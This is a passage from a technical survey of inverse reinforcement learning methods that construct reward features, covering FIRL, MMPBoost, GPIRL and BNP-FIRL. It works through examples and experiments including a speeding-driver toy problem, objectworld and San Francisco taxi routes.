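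An unrestricted tree would keep splitting until it reproduced every small variation in the reward. To prevent this, before FIRL splits a group, it sets the reward of all the group's states to their average, recomputes the optimal policy, and compares this policy with the demonstrations. If they still agree, the group becomes a leaf and keeps the average reward. Otherwise FIRL splits it. This check needs the transition model a second time, to recompute the optimal policy. Arora and Doshi describe the search as one for a minimal tree whose conjunctions make the reward consistent with the demonstrations.

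FIRL grows the tree from the root in every round, so it can undo earlier splits. A split made in one round disappears in the next if the states on either side of it now have similar rewards. The second term of the objective encourages these mergers, most strongly between groups deep in the tree, where long conjunctions are more likely to reflect chance.

Later tree methods control size differently. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) learns from people's preferences between trajectories rather than from demonstrations. Its algorithm also chooses splits that reduce squared error, but it first grows the tree to a maximum size. It then undoes the splits one at a time back to the root and keeps the version that best balances accuracy against complexity. This avoids recomputing a policy for every candidate leaf.

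### One round by hand

The speeding driver problem has four states, one for each combination of speed (slow or fast) and police presence (near or not). At each step the driver chooses the speed for the next step, while police presence never changes. The demonstrations cover all four states, and in them the driver always chooses slow when police are near and fast otherwise.

On the empty road, the driver's policy has value $R(\text{fast})/(1-\gamma)$ from the fast state and $R(\text{slow})+\gamma R(\text{fast})/(1-\gamma)$ from the slow state. These values differ by $R(\text{fast})-R(\text{slow})$, and the constraints require $\gamma$ times this difference to be at least $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=\gamma$, which only fixes the units, the reward for fast must be at least 1 higher than the reward for slow on an empty road. Similarly, the reward for slow must be at least 1 higher than the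 reward for fast near the police.

FIRL starts without any features, so the first program keeps all four rewards as close to zero as possible. Rewards of ½ for one state and −½ for the other create a gap of 1 while staying closest to zero.

| State | Demonstrated choice | First optimization | After the tree | Second optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, no police | fast | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| fast, no police | fast | ½ | ½ | 1 |
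| slow, police near | slow | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| fast, police near | slow | −½ | −½ | −1 |

The fitting step first checks whether one group is enough. Averaging all four rewards gives every state a reward of 0, which makes every policy optimal, so the check fails and the tree needs a split. Suppose it splits on speed. The two slow states have rewards of −½ and ½, which average 0. With both at 0, fast still earns more than slow on the empty road and less near the police, so the demonstrations remain optimal and "slow" becomes a leaf. The two fast states also average 0, but setting them to 0 too would make the driver indifferent to speed, so FIRL splits them on "police near".

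The tree now has three leaves: "slow", "fast and no police near", and "fast and police near". The third is the conjunction that the supplied list lacked.

In the second round, the optimization step uses these three groups. A reward of 0 for slow, 1 for fast on an empty road and −1 for fast near the police satisfies every constraint. This reward is constant within each group, so its departure from the features is zero, apart from a negligible effect of the merging penalty. Adding the same constant to all the rewards would change nothing. The values 0, 1 and −1 are the driver's true rewards, although their scale matches only because of the choice of $\varepsilon$.

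The example also depends on a lucky tie-break. Splitting on speed and splitting on police both leave the variance unchanged, because each split puts a ½ and a −½ in both groups. An algorithm that stopped when no test reduced the variance would stop at the root. FIRL continues because the single group fails the check on behaviour, but it has no basis for choosing speed over police. If it splits on police first, neither resulting group passes the check, and the round ends with one feature for each state and the rewards in the first column of numbers.

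Under those rewards, driving slowly past the police earns as much as speeding on an empty road. This makes no difference on the road where the demonstrations took place, since the driver can't affect where the police are. Given a choice of routes, the real driver would take the one without police, but an agent with the four-feature reward would have no preference. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several of the best-known IRL methods as choosing arbitrarily among the rewards that fit the behaviour. FIRL's preference for small trees narrows the choice, but doesn't always reduce it to a single reward.

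FIRL builds a different tree if the recordings contain only empty roads. The program then leaves both police states at 0, since no constraint requires anything else, and assigns −½ to slow and ½ to fast on the empty road. Speed is now the better first test. Averaging gives "fast" a reward of ¼ and "slow" −¼, and both groups pass the check, so FIRL stops with two features. An agent following this reward would speed past the police. FIRL constructs a conjunction only when some recorded choice requires it. This protects it from distractors, but it also extends the simplest explanation to situations the expert never faced.

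The tree that FIRL builds assigns rewards according to component features rather than particular states. Levine and colleagues point out that the reward carries over to any new environment where those features are meaningful. On a new road, one runs each state through the tree's tests, reads the reward at the leaf it reaches, and computes a new optimal policy with the new transition model.

### Boosting with classifiers

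Before FIRL, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues had published MMPBoost, a 2007 method that also adds features during learning. It builds on maximum margin planning (MMP), a linear method from the year before. MMP looks for weights under which the expert's path beats every other path by a margin, and it requires a larger margin over paths that differ more from the expert's. To find the strongest competing path, it adds a bonus for states the expert did not visit and plans the best path under the resulting reward.

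MMPBoost applies boosting, a technique that builds a complicated predictor by repeatedly adding simple ones that correct its current errors. It first fits a linear reward to the supplied features, as MMP does. It then plans the strongest rival path under that reward and trains a classifier to tell the states on this path from the states on the expert's path. The classifier's output becomes a new feature, the algorithm refits the reward, and the cycle repeats. If the rival path keeps passing police cars at speed and the expert's never does, a decision tree can learn "fast and police near" as a feature that separates them, and the reward can then give that feature a negative weight.

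MMPBoost therefore constructs features but does not select among the supplied ones. The entire original list, including distractors, stays in the reward from the first iteration, and the classifiers may use any of it. The classifiers are trained only on states from the expert's path and the current rival's. In a long list of irrelevant properties, some will by chance be common on one path and rare on the other, and a classifier cannot distinguish these from the real cause.

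FIRL optimizes over all the states at once. Where the demonstrations don't constrain the reward, FIRL leaves it at the group average, so there is no variation for an irrelevant component to explain. Levine and colleagues give this global view as the intuitive reason for FIRL's advantage, but note that the two algorithms had yet to be compared theoretically. FIRL can still make the same mistake if an irrelevant component happens to correlate with the expert's choices in the demonstrated states.

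### The highway experiment

Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent could change lanes and drive at speeds from 1 to 4, while all other vehicles moved at speed 1. Each of these was a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The component features recorded the agent's speed and lane, and whether a vehicle of a given type was within a given number of car-lengths ahead of or behind the agent, in its own lane or a neighbouring one. Only a few of these features were relevant to the experts' behaviour.

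The researchers programmed two experts. The "lawful" driver drives fast but doesn't exceed speed 2 in the right lane or speed 3 in the middle lane. The "outlaw" also drives fast but slows to speed 2 or less within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The first preference links speed to lane and the second links speed to distance from police, so no weighted sum of the separate components can express either one. Each algorithm learned from 30 recorded drives on one stretch of road, and the researchers then tested its reward on new stretches.

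The researchers ran three versions of MMPBoost. The standard version had all the components from the start. The others started with a single component and could bring in the rest only through the classifiers, which gave the algorithm a crude form of selection. Version S started with "speed is 1" and version L with "in the middle lane". The classifiers were decision trees of depth 5, and the researchers ran the standard version for 8 iterations and the others for 16, after trying a variety of settings.

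In the table, misprediction is the percentage of states in which the learned policy takes a different action from the expert's. Distance is the gap between the two policies' feature expectations.

| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Lawful: distance | Lawful: mean speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
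| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost S | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost L | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

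FIRL came closest to both experts on misprediction and on feature expectations. Its distance from the lawful driver was less than a quarter of MMP's. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and MMP drove at the minimum speed almost all the time, although both experts liked to go fast. A linear reward that can't represent when speed is good has to give speed the same weight in every situation, and these methods sacrificed matching the experts' speed to match the many other components better.

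The misprediction figures are less impressive. Even FIRL disagreed with the expert in more than a fifth of the states and beat MMP by only about four percentage points, although FIRL's policy drove like the expert and MMP's crawled. Many of the disagreements are probably in states that a car seldom reaches, or where several actions are about equally good. The distance and speed figures depend on where the car actually goes, and they separate the methods much more clearly.

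Mean speed can also make a policy look better than it is. MMPBoost S matched the lawful expert's mean speed to three decimal places, but the researchers' videos show it speeding in the right lane at times. When trained on the outlaw, it often sped near police cars. Because it sped in the wrong situations despite matching the mean, its feature-expectation distance is still more than three times FIRL's.

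The three versions of MMPBoost show how much the result depends on the starting feature. They use the same demonstrations and components, yet their mean speeds on the lawful task were 2.410 for version S, 1.503 for version L and 1.068 for the standard version. The researchers chose "speed is 1" as a starting feature because they knew that the other methods went wrong by driving at speed 1, and they expected it to give the best results. Someone working with an unfamiliar expert wouldn't know this. The dependence doesn't show on every measure, though. Version L's distance was slightly smaller than version S's on both tasks, even though its speed was much further off.

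The comparison also helps separate two explanations for MMP's failure, which are that it can't express a conjunction and that it has to handle many distractors. Standard MMPBoost can build conjunctions but did no better than MMP, so on this highway being able to construct features was not enough when the algorithm also kept all the supplied ones. Withholding the distractors at the start helped, but not enough to reproduce the experts' rules. In econirl's benchmark there were no distractors, and the missing interaction alone caused the poor result.

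The test favoured FIRL in several ways. FIRL's inventors ran the comparison, and the experts followed rules that a short list of conjunctions expresses perfectly. Both experts also made no mistakes, as FIRL assumes. The published table gives no measure of spread, so it's hard to say whether the small difference in misprediction between FIRL and MMPBoost S would persist on other roads.

### Gridworlds without a list of regions

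For the gridworld tests in the same paper, the researchers divided each grid into 64 regions of equal size and gave each region a random reward instead of one based on driving rules. Earlier methods received either the 64 regions as features, which is the ideal basis for this problem, or one feature for every cell. FIRL instead received components that tested whether the agent was past a given column or row.

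Conjunctions of such tests can mark out any rectangle. For example, "past column 8, not past column 16, past row 24 and not past row 32" picks out one region of a 64 by 64 grid. The components are therefore enough to build the ideal basis, but they don't include the basis itself. A separate feature for every cell can also express the true reward, but only rectangular features apply what is learned about one cell to its whole region.

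Because of this flexibility, FIRL was often slower than the methods that already had the regions. In each round, it solves an optimization problem over the whole grid and recomputes policies while it builds the tree.

### What FIRL still needs from its designer

FIRL works on a finite list of states, so a continuous position or speed has to be cut into intervals before the algorithm can start. The optimization step solves for a reward and a value for each state, with one constraint for each pair of state and action. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with five actions produces about 82,000 constraints. Bobu and colleagues consider FIRL effective in discrete problems but unsuitable for continuous ones, and they object that it relies on hand-made integer components rather than raw states.

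The list of components must also include every property that matters. Suppose the four states still record whether police are near, but the designer leaves "police near" off the list. The optimization step will again put the two fast states at ½ and −½. No test can separate them, so the tree never passes the check on behaviour and the departure from the features never falls to zero, however many rounds the algorithm runs. If the expert is faultless, a persistent departure is a sign that a component is missing. A long list of irrelevant components can hide this sign, because some combination of them will usually separate the two states by accident. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) identifies the need for relevant components as an assumption of earlier feature-construction methods, and instead builds candidate features as nonlinear functions of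 the states on the expert's trajectories.

Each state belongs to exactly one leaf, so some simple rewards require many leaves. For example, a driver's reward might be the sum of separate amounts for speed (four levels), lane (three) and distance to the next car (six). An ordinary linear basis needs 13 features to represent it. A tree that reproduces the sum exactly needs 72 leaves, one for every combination, and has to repeat the same tests for lane and distance under each speed. FIRL may stop with fewer leaves if a rougher reward explains the demonstrations, but it then has the wrong reward for situations the demonstrations did not cover. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats a criticism that FIRL has only a limited ability to represent nonlinear combinations of features. With discrete components, a deep enough tree can represent any combination, so the difficulty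 is the number of leaves it needs and the amount of evidence for each. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), kept the conjunctions but replaced the tree with a probability distribution over sets of them.

Finally, the constraints cannot accommodate mistakes in the demonstrations. If the driver in the four-state problem slows down just once on an empty road, the recordings contain both choices in the "fast, no police" state, and the program has to make the two equally good. But the recordings from the "slow, no police" state require fast to be strictly better, and since each action leads to the same places from either state, no reward satisfies both constraints. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), which also poses IRL as a program with optimality constraints, modifies some of them to admit trajectories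 that are strongly inconsistent with optimal behaviour. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), published by FIRL's inventors a year after FIRL, replaces both the hard constraints and the tree with a probabilistic model that tolerates suboptimal demonstrations.

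## Inferring which features matter with probabilistic models

Two of FIRL's successors also start from a long list of component features, but they replace its strict constraints and its tree with probabilities. Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL), which Levine and colleagues published in 2011, learns how much each supplied feature matters and allows the reward to be a nonlinear function of these features, but it builds no new ones. BNP-FIRL, the Bayesian nonparametric method that Choi and Kim published in 2013, still builds conjunctions, but the demonstrations influence how many.

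### A Gaussian process over feature values

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance of each pair of values. In GPIRL the inputs are the feature values of states and the outputs are the states' rewards. The kernel is

$$k(x_i,x_j)=v\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_m \lambda_m\,(x_{im}-x_{jm})^2\Big),$$

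where $x_{im}$ is the value of feature $m$ in state $i$, $v$ is the overall variance of the reward, and $\lambda_m$ is the relevance weight of feature $m$. States with similar features have strongly correlated rewards. The larger $\lambda_m$ is, the more a difference in feature $m$ weakens the correlation, and a feature with $\lambda_m = 0$ has no effect on the reward at all.

In the speeding driver example, the features are "fast" and "police near". If the weight on "police near" is 0, the rewards for speeding past the police and speeding on an empty road have a correlation of 1, so they must be equal. The correlation falls to 0.61 at a weight of 1 and 0.14 at a weight of 4. The recorded choices are more probable when the two rewards can differ, so fitting the model raises the weight. Once both features have positive weights, the four states can take any four rewards, so nobody has to supply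 or build the feature "fast and police near".

Some rewards are still more probable than others under the prior. With both weights and the variance at 1, the prior subtracts 4.0 from the log probability of the driver's true reward. It subtracts only 1.6 for a reward of the same overall size in which speed and police contribute separately (+1 for "fast", −1 for "police near"). Inferring an interaction therefore takes more evidence from the demonstrations than inferring a plain sum.

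### The two-part likelihood

In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the analyst has noisy measurements of the outputs. In IRL nobody measures the rewards, so GPIRL has to infer them along with the kernel. It uses a set of points in feature space, called inducing points, and searches for the rewards $u$ at those points and the kernel parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\log P(D \mid r) + \log P(u,\theta), \qquad r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u.$$

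Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points, and $K_{ru}$ holds those between all states and the inducing points. The formula for $r$ gives the Gaussian process's mean prediction of every state's reward. A full treatment would average over all reward functions compatible with $u$, but that integral has no closed form, so Levine and colleagues used only the mean.

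The term $\log P(D\mid r)$ measures how well the reward explains the behaviour. It comes from the maximum causal entropy model and equals the sum of $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ over the recorded choices, where

$$Q(s,a)=r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

GPIRL has to solve these equations again for every reward it tries, and each solution uses the transition model. A poor action in the recordings would rule a reward out in FIRL, but in GPIRL it only lowers the reward's likelihood.

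The other term measures how plausible the rewards and the kernel are before anyone looks at the behaviour:

$$\log P(u,\theta) = -\tfrac12 u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi+\log P(\theta),$$

with $n$ inducing points. The quadratic term penalises different rewards for states that the kernel treats as alike. The determinant term favours simple kernels, in which few features matter. Together they balance a simple reward against a close fit to the demonstrations.

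### Why the likelihood can run to infinity

Without a suitable prior $P(\theta)$, this objective has a useless maximum. As all the relevance weights shrink towards zero, the rewards at different inducing points become perfectly correlated, so the determinant $|K_{uu}|$ falls to zero and $-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|$ grows without limit. As Levine and colleagues explain, measurement noise and the need to fit the measured outputs prevent this in ordinary regression. In GPIRL the outputs can vary, and if $u$ also shrinks to zero, the quadratic term can stay small.

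The demonstrations don't prevent it either. With five available actions, a zero reward gives each recorded choice a log probability of −1.6. This loss is finite and the gain is unlimited, so the optimiser would return the all-zero reward and mark every feature as irrelevant.

Levine and colleagues made two changes. They assumed a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which keeps distinct points from being perfectly correlated as long as at least one feature has a positive weight. They also added the prior

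$$\log P(\theta) = -\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\big[K_{uu}^{-1}\big]_{ij}^2-\sum_m\log(1+\lambda_m).$$

The entries of $K_{uu}^{-1}$ reflect how strongly the rewards at two points vary together when the rewards at all other points are fixed. They become infinite when a point is redundant.

Two inducing points with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ show why this works. The gain from the determinant term is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.8 at $\rho=0.9$ and 2.0 at $\rho=0.99$. The new penalty is 50 at $\rho=0.9$ and 5,000 at $\rho=0.99$, so it outweighs the gain long before the correlation reaches 1. The penalty also stops the variance $v$ from collapsing to zero, which would cause the same failure. The sum over $\log(1+\lambda_m)$ encourages sparse weights so that distractor features drop out.

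### Inducing points and sharp edges

GPIRL has to invert $K_{uu}$ at each step of the search, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. The simplest choice is to use the feature values of every state, but on a grid with 1,024 cells, using 100 inducing points instead reduces the computation for the inversion by a factor of about a thousand. Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, but nobody knows in advance where to put them.

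The kernel also favours rewards that change smoothly with the features, but many rewards jump at a threshold, such as two car-lengths from a police car. To handle such jumps, GPIRL can first pass each continuous feature through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stretches the range around one value and flattens the rest, and learn the curve's position and steepness. A steep curve in the wrong place gives the search almost no information about which way to move it, so Levine and colleagues restarted the search from several random settings.

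A kernel can represent many more reward functions than a short list of weighted features can, but not all of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which uses a kernel for the reward, has to assume that the expert's reward lies in the kernel's function class. If it doesn't, the method recovers only a projection of the reward onto that class.

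### The objectworld benchmark

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative where only the first condition holds, and zero elsewhere. The other outer colours and all inner colours are distractors.

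The learner receives either the distance to the nearest object of each colour or a list of yes-or-no features, such as "closer than 5 cells to inner colour 2". There are 128 of these yes-or-no features with two colours and 768 with twelve. Being near colour 1 is good or bad depending on colour 2, so the reward can't be written as a weighted sum of the distances.

Each demonstration lasted 8 steps. After learning, the researchers computed the expected value difference on the original grid and on four transfer environments with the objects in new places, repeating each test 8 times. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 recorded moves on a grid of 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations, it still did so as the number of colours rose from two to twelve.

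FIRL and the linear maximum entropy method improved with more demonstrations but still did worse than GPIRL. The linear method couldn't represent the reward, and FIRL probably suffered because the demonstrations weren't optimal. Levine and colleagues say they chose tests that would be hard for linear methods, and they expect those methods to do about as well as GPIRL when a good linear basis is already known.

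On the simulated highway, where the driver again slows down near police, GPIRL did only modestly better than earlier methods on the training road when the features were discrete, but its advantage on new roads was large. The earlier methods had learned rewards that reproduced the driving on the training road without depending on the right features. When people supplied the demonstrations, GPIRL also came closer to the intended policy than the earlier methods did.

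Researchers still use both the benchmark and the general approach. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) tests a new form of reward on objectworld, comparing it with linear and neural-network rewards but not with GPIRL. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses a Gaussian process for rewards inferred from people's comparisons, on the grounds that a smooth kernel can need less data than a neural network when each question takes a person's time. It fixes the kernel's length scale at 0.65 in advance, so it uses the smoothness but not GPIRL's learned relevance weights.

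### A prior over conjunctions

BNP-FIRL keeps the linear form $r=\Phi w$ and treats the columns of $\Phi$ as unknown. Each column is a conjunction of the $M$ supplied components or their negations. Three sets of binary variables define these conjunctions:

- $x_m$ is 1 if component $m$ is in use anywhere.
- $Z_{mk}$ is 1 if component $m$ belongs to constructed feature $k$.
- $U_{mk}$ is 1 if the component appears as it stands and 0 if it appears negated.

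Component $m$ appears in feature $k$ only if both $x_m$ and $Z_{mk}$ are 1. For the speeding driver, the model can make one feature from "fast" alone and another from "fast" and "police near" together. A fast car near the police has both features, so with weights of 1 and −2 its reward is −1. FIRL's leaves can't overlap, so FIRL needs separate leaves for driving fast near the police and driving fast away from them.

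The number of columns, $K$, isn't fixed in advance. The prior on $Z$ is the Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced and which takes its name from a story about diners at an endless buffet. In BNP-FIRL, the diners are the components and the dishes are the constructed features. The first diner takes a number of dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha$. Diner $i$ takes each previously tried dish $j$ with probability $\zeta_j/i$, where $\zeta_j$ is the number of earlier diners who took it, and then tries a number of new dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha/i$. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012) explains that the same distribution results from starting with $K$ dishes, each with its own random popularity, and letting $K$ go to infinity. The order of the diners doesn't affect the probability of the outcome.

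After $M$ diners, the expected number of dishes is $\alpha(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M)$. With 128 components and $\alpha=1$, this is about 5.4, although there are $3^{128}$ (roughly $10^{61}$) possible conjunctions. The prior therefore favours a short list of features without setting a maximum.

Without the variables $x_m$, the conjunctions would be far too long. Each diner takes a Poisson-distributed number of dishes with mean $\alpha$, a restriction that *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (Doshi-Velez, 2015) aims to remove. In the example, 128 components would appear about 128 times across 5.4 conjunctions. Each conjunction would then have more than 20 conditions, and hardly any state would satisfy them. Choi and Kim therefore give $x$ a prior that favours few components, which removes most of the conditions.

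The full model generates behaviour in this order:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\kappa\sim\text{Beta}(b_1,b_2),\quad x_m\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\kappa),\quad Z\sim\text{IBP}(\alpha),\quad U_{mk}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\tfrac12),\\
&w_k\sim P(w),\quad \Phi=f(x,Z,U),\quad r=\Phi w,\quad P(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the probability that a component is in use, and $f$ assembles the conjunctions. The last expression is the Boltzmann behaviour model, which Choi and Kim took from Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL.

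### The sampling loop

Learning means finding which combinations of $x$, $Z$, $U$ and $w$ are probable given the demonstrations. BNP-FIRL does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes one part of the current combination at a time so that, in the long run, it visits combinations in proportion to their probability. Each sweep has five steps:

1. For every component, draw $x_m$ again. The probability of each value is proportional to the likelihood of the demonstrations under that value times a prior factor, and the factor for 1 grows with the number of other components in use.
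2. For every component in every constructed feature, draw $U_{mk}$ again from the likelihood alone, since the prior gives negation even odds.
3. Draw $Z_{mk}$ again for each constructed feature that contains some other component. The prior factor for including component $m$ is the number of other components already in the feature.
4. For each component, propose a Poisson number of new features, with mean $\alpha/M$, and random weights for them. Accept the proposal with probability 1 if it raises the likelihood, and otherwise with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old.
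5. Propose a small random change to each weight, and accept or reject it by the same rule with the prior on the weights included.

Every comparison of likelihoods needs the optimal Q-values under a changed reward, so the algorithm must solve the decision problem again with the transition model. With 128 components and 4 constructed features, one sweep considers up to about 1,300 changes. Many of these, such as negating an unused component, don't affect the reward, and a program can skip them. The rest still require far more planning than a method that only fits weights does.

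Recent work reduces this cost for related models. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) runs the sampling in parallel for an earlier model of Choi and Kim's, which handles demonstrations from several experts. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning altogether. Their method learns a distribution over optimal Q-values and then obtains the reward in one step from

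$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

On 100 random 8 by 8 grids, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for an earlier fast approximation. The method does not produce formulas like BNP-FIRL's, because it encodes states with a neural network.

### What BNP-FIRL found in objectworld

Choi and Kim used a version of objectworld in which each object has a single colour. The reward is 1 near both colours 1 and 2, −2 near colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere. A cell is near colour 1 if it is less than 3 cells away, and near colour 2 if it is less than 2 cells away. They compared BNP-FIRL with FIRL and GPIRL, for which Levine and colleagues had released their code, on 10 training grids, each with 10 transfer grids.

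With optimal demonstrations, BNP-FIRL had a lower expected value difference than FIRL and about the same as GPIRL. With deliberately noisy demonstrations it did better than both. It needed only 4 constructed features, while FIRL produced 21. Choi and Kim attribute the advantage over FIRL mainly to BNP-FIRL's features overlapping, so that a state can have several at once.

These are the four features:

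| Weight | Constructed feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | at least 9 cells from colour 3 |

Since the features overlap, the reward of a cell is the sum of every weight that applies to it:

| Position | True reward | Learned, colour 3 within 9 cells | Learned, colour 3 farther away |
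|---|---|---|---|
| near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| elsewhere | 0 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

The signs are right, and BNP-FIRL found both thresholds, 3 cells and 2 cells. It had 128 candidates to choose from if there were four colours, as in their main test. The overall size of the numbers means little, because under a soft behaviour model a very consistent expert looks like one with large rewards. The ratio of penalty to prize matters, and it should be 2. Measured from the "elsewhere" row, it is 2.2 where colour 3 is close and 1.3 where it is far.

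Colour 3 should have no effect. An agent with the learned reward would cross the penalised zone more readily when colour 3 is far away, and on an empty part of the grid it would move away from colour 3 to gain the extra 0.51. These errors need not hurt performance much in objectworld, where the best policy is usually to reach the rewarded cells and stay there. The same reward could do worse in an environment where the agent often has to choose between accepting a penalty and taking a detour.

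The table describes the single most probable sample, while Choi and Kim computed the expected value difference from the average reward over all samples. Averaging can reduce the effect of an accidental condition such as the one on colour 3, but an average over different sets of features can't be written as a short list of formulas. BNP-FIRL's most readable result is therefore not quite the reward for which the good scores were measured.

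On the simulated highway, with 31 components and 200 recorded steps, BNP-FIRL again did better than FIRL but slightly worse than GPIRL.

### Predicting taxi routes

To test the method on people rather than simulated experts, Choi and Kim used GPS records of taxis in San Francisco. They selected 500 trips by 10 taxis, averaging 2.27 miles, and matched them to a map of 20,531 road segments. Each segment is a state, and each action is a choice of the next segment at an intersection. Every trip has its own destination and so its own decision problem, but all the trips share the same features and weights. Choi and Kim left FIRL and GPIRL out of this experiment because neither was easy to adapt to many decision problems with a shared reward.

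The components described the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of the turn. All the weights had to be negative, so that each segment gives a negative reward and the driver heads for the destination. The transition model is unusually reliable here because it comes from the road map.

In the table, turn accuracy is the share of intersections where the method predicted the driver's choice. Route accuracy is the share of the distance for which it predicted the right road segments. The figures come from five-fold cross-validation, with standard errors in brackets.

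| Method | Turn accuracy (%) | Route accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 (0.14) | 32.91 (0.21) |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.79 (0.21) | 43.42 (0.23) |
| Maximum entropy IRL on the components | 80.27 (0.67) | 42.80 (1.07) |
| Bayesian IRL on the components | 84.97 (0.58) | 46.87 (0.92) |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22 (0.24) | 48.42 (0.54) |
| BNP-FIRL, average reward | 86.28 (0.18) | 48.70 (0.70) |

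BNP-FIRL's route accuracy is almost 16 percentage points above that of the shortest path. Bayesian IRL with weights on the plain components already gains 14 points, so most of this gain doesn't come from constructing features. The remaining 1.8 points are about one and a half times the combined standard error, assuming the two results are independent, so the evidence that constructing features improves route accuracy is weak. The improvement in turn accuracy is a little clearer, at about two standard errors. Counting how often the drivers used each feature, without IRL, did slightly better than maximum entropy IRL on both measures.

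The learned features help explain the small margin. BNP-FIRL returned nine, six of which were single components or their negations. "Hard left turn" had the most negative weight, at −2.40. The longest conjunction had a weight of −1.98 and covered highway turns other than a soft right, which drivers use to take an exit ramp. A linear reward on the components can't express this exception. But there were few such exceptions, and the supplied list was already adequate for most of what the drivers cared about.

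### Formulas or relevance weights

Choi and Kim present the readable formulas as BNP-FIRL's main advantage over GPIRL. GPIRL's relevance weights show which features matter but not how they combine. In the driving example, positive weights on "fast" and "police near" could describe either a driver who dislikes police everywhere or one who minds them only when speeding. The size of a weight is also hard to interpret, because it measures how quickly the reward can change with a feature and depends on the feature's units. Recording a distance in half-metres instead of metres, for example, divides the weight by four.

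The formulas are easier to check than GPIRL's weights. Anyone reading the objectworld list can see that colour 3 has got in and delete it, whereas a small positive weight on colour 3 in GPIRL would not show what the colour does. But overlapping formulas can mislead a reader who takes them one at a time. Choi and Kim conclude from the taxi weights that drivers prefer primary streets (−0.11) to highways (−0.27), which they attribute to the short trips. A two-way primary street also matches "not a highway and not one-way", at −0.41, so its total is −0.52 or lower. A one-way highway with a limit of 30 to 40 mph totals only −0.27 for a driver going straight on. Highways become the worse choice when the limit is above 40 mph, which adds −1.38. The learned reward therefore penalises fast roads more than highways as such.

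One can also look for conjunctions in a reward that contains no formulas. Rusu and colleagues fitted a reward to the paths that 18 visitors took through a museum gallery, using the distances to 13 exhibits as features. They then varied two distances at a time, held the other features at their medians, and subtracted the best approximation in which the two distances contribute separately, leaving only their interaction. Some interaction was bound to appear, because their hyperbolic reward function doesn't split into separate contributions. As a check, they found that the interactions correlated with a measure of whether the same visitors approached both exhibits, although a visitor may approach both simply because they like each one. The same method would work on a reward learned by GPIRL. However, it has to examine each pair separately, and it would miss a rule that involves three features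 but doesn't show up in any pair.

Neither method can make up for a missing component. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) goes further and classes IRL with an Indian buffet prior as feature selection, because that approach assumes that the features are known. This understates what BNP-FIRL does, since it builds conjunctions that nobody supplied, although the designer does supply the components.

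### A reward that depends on a count

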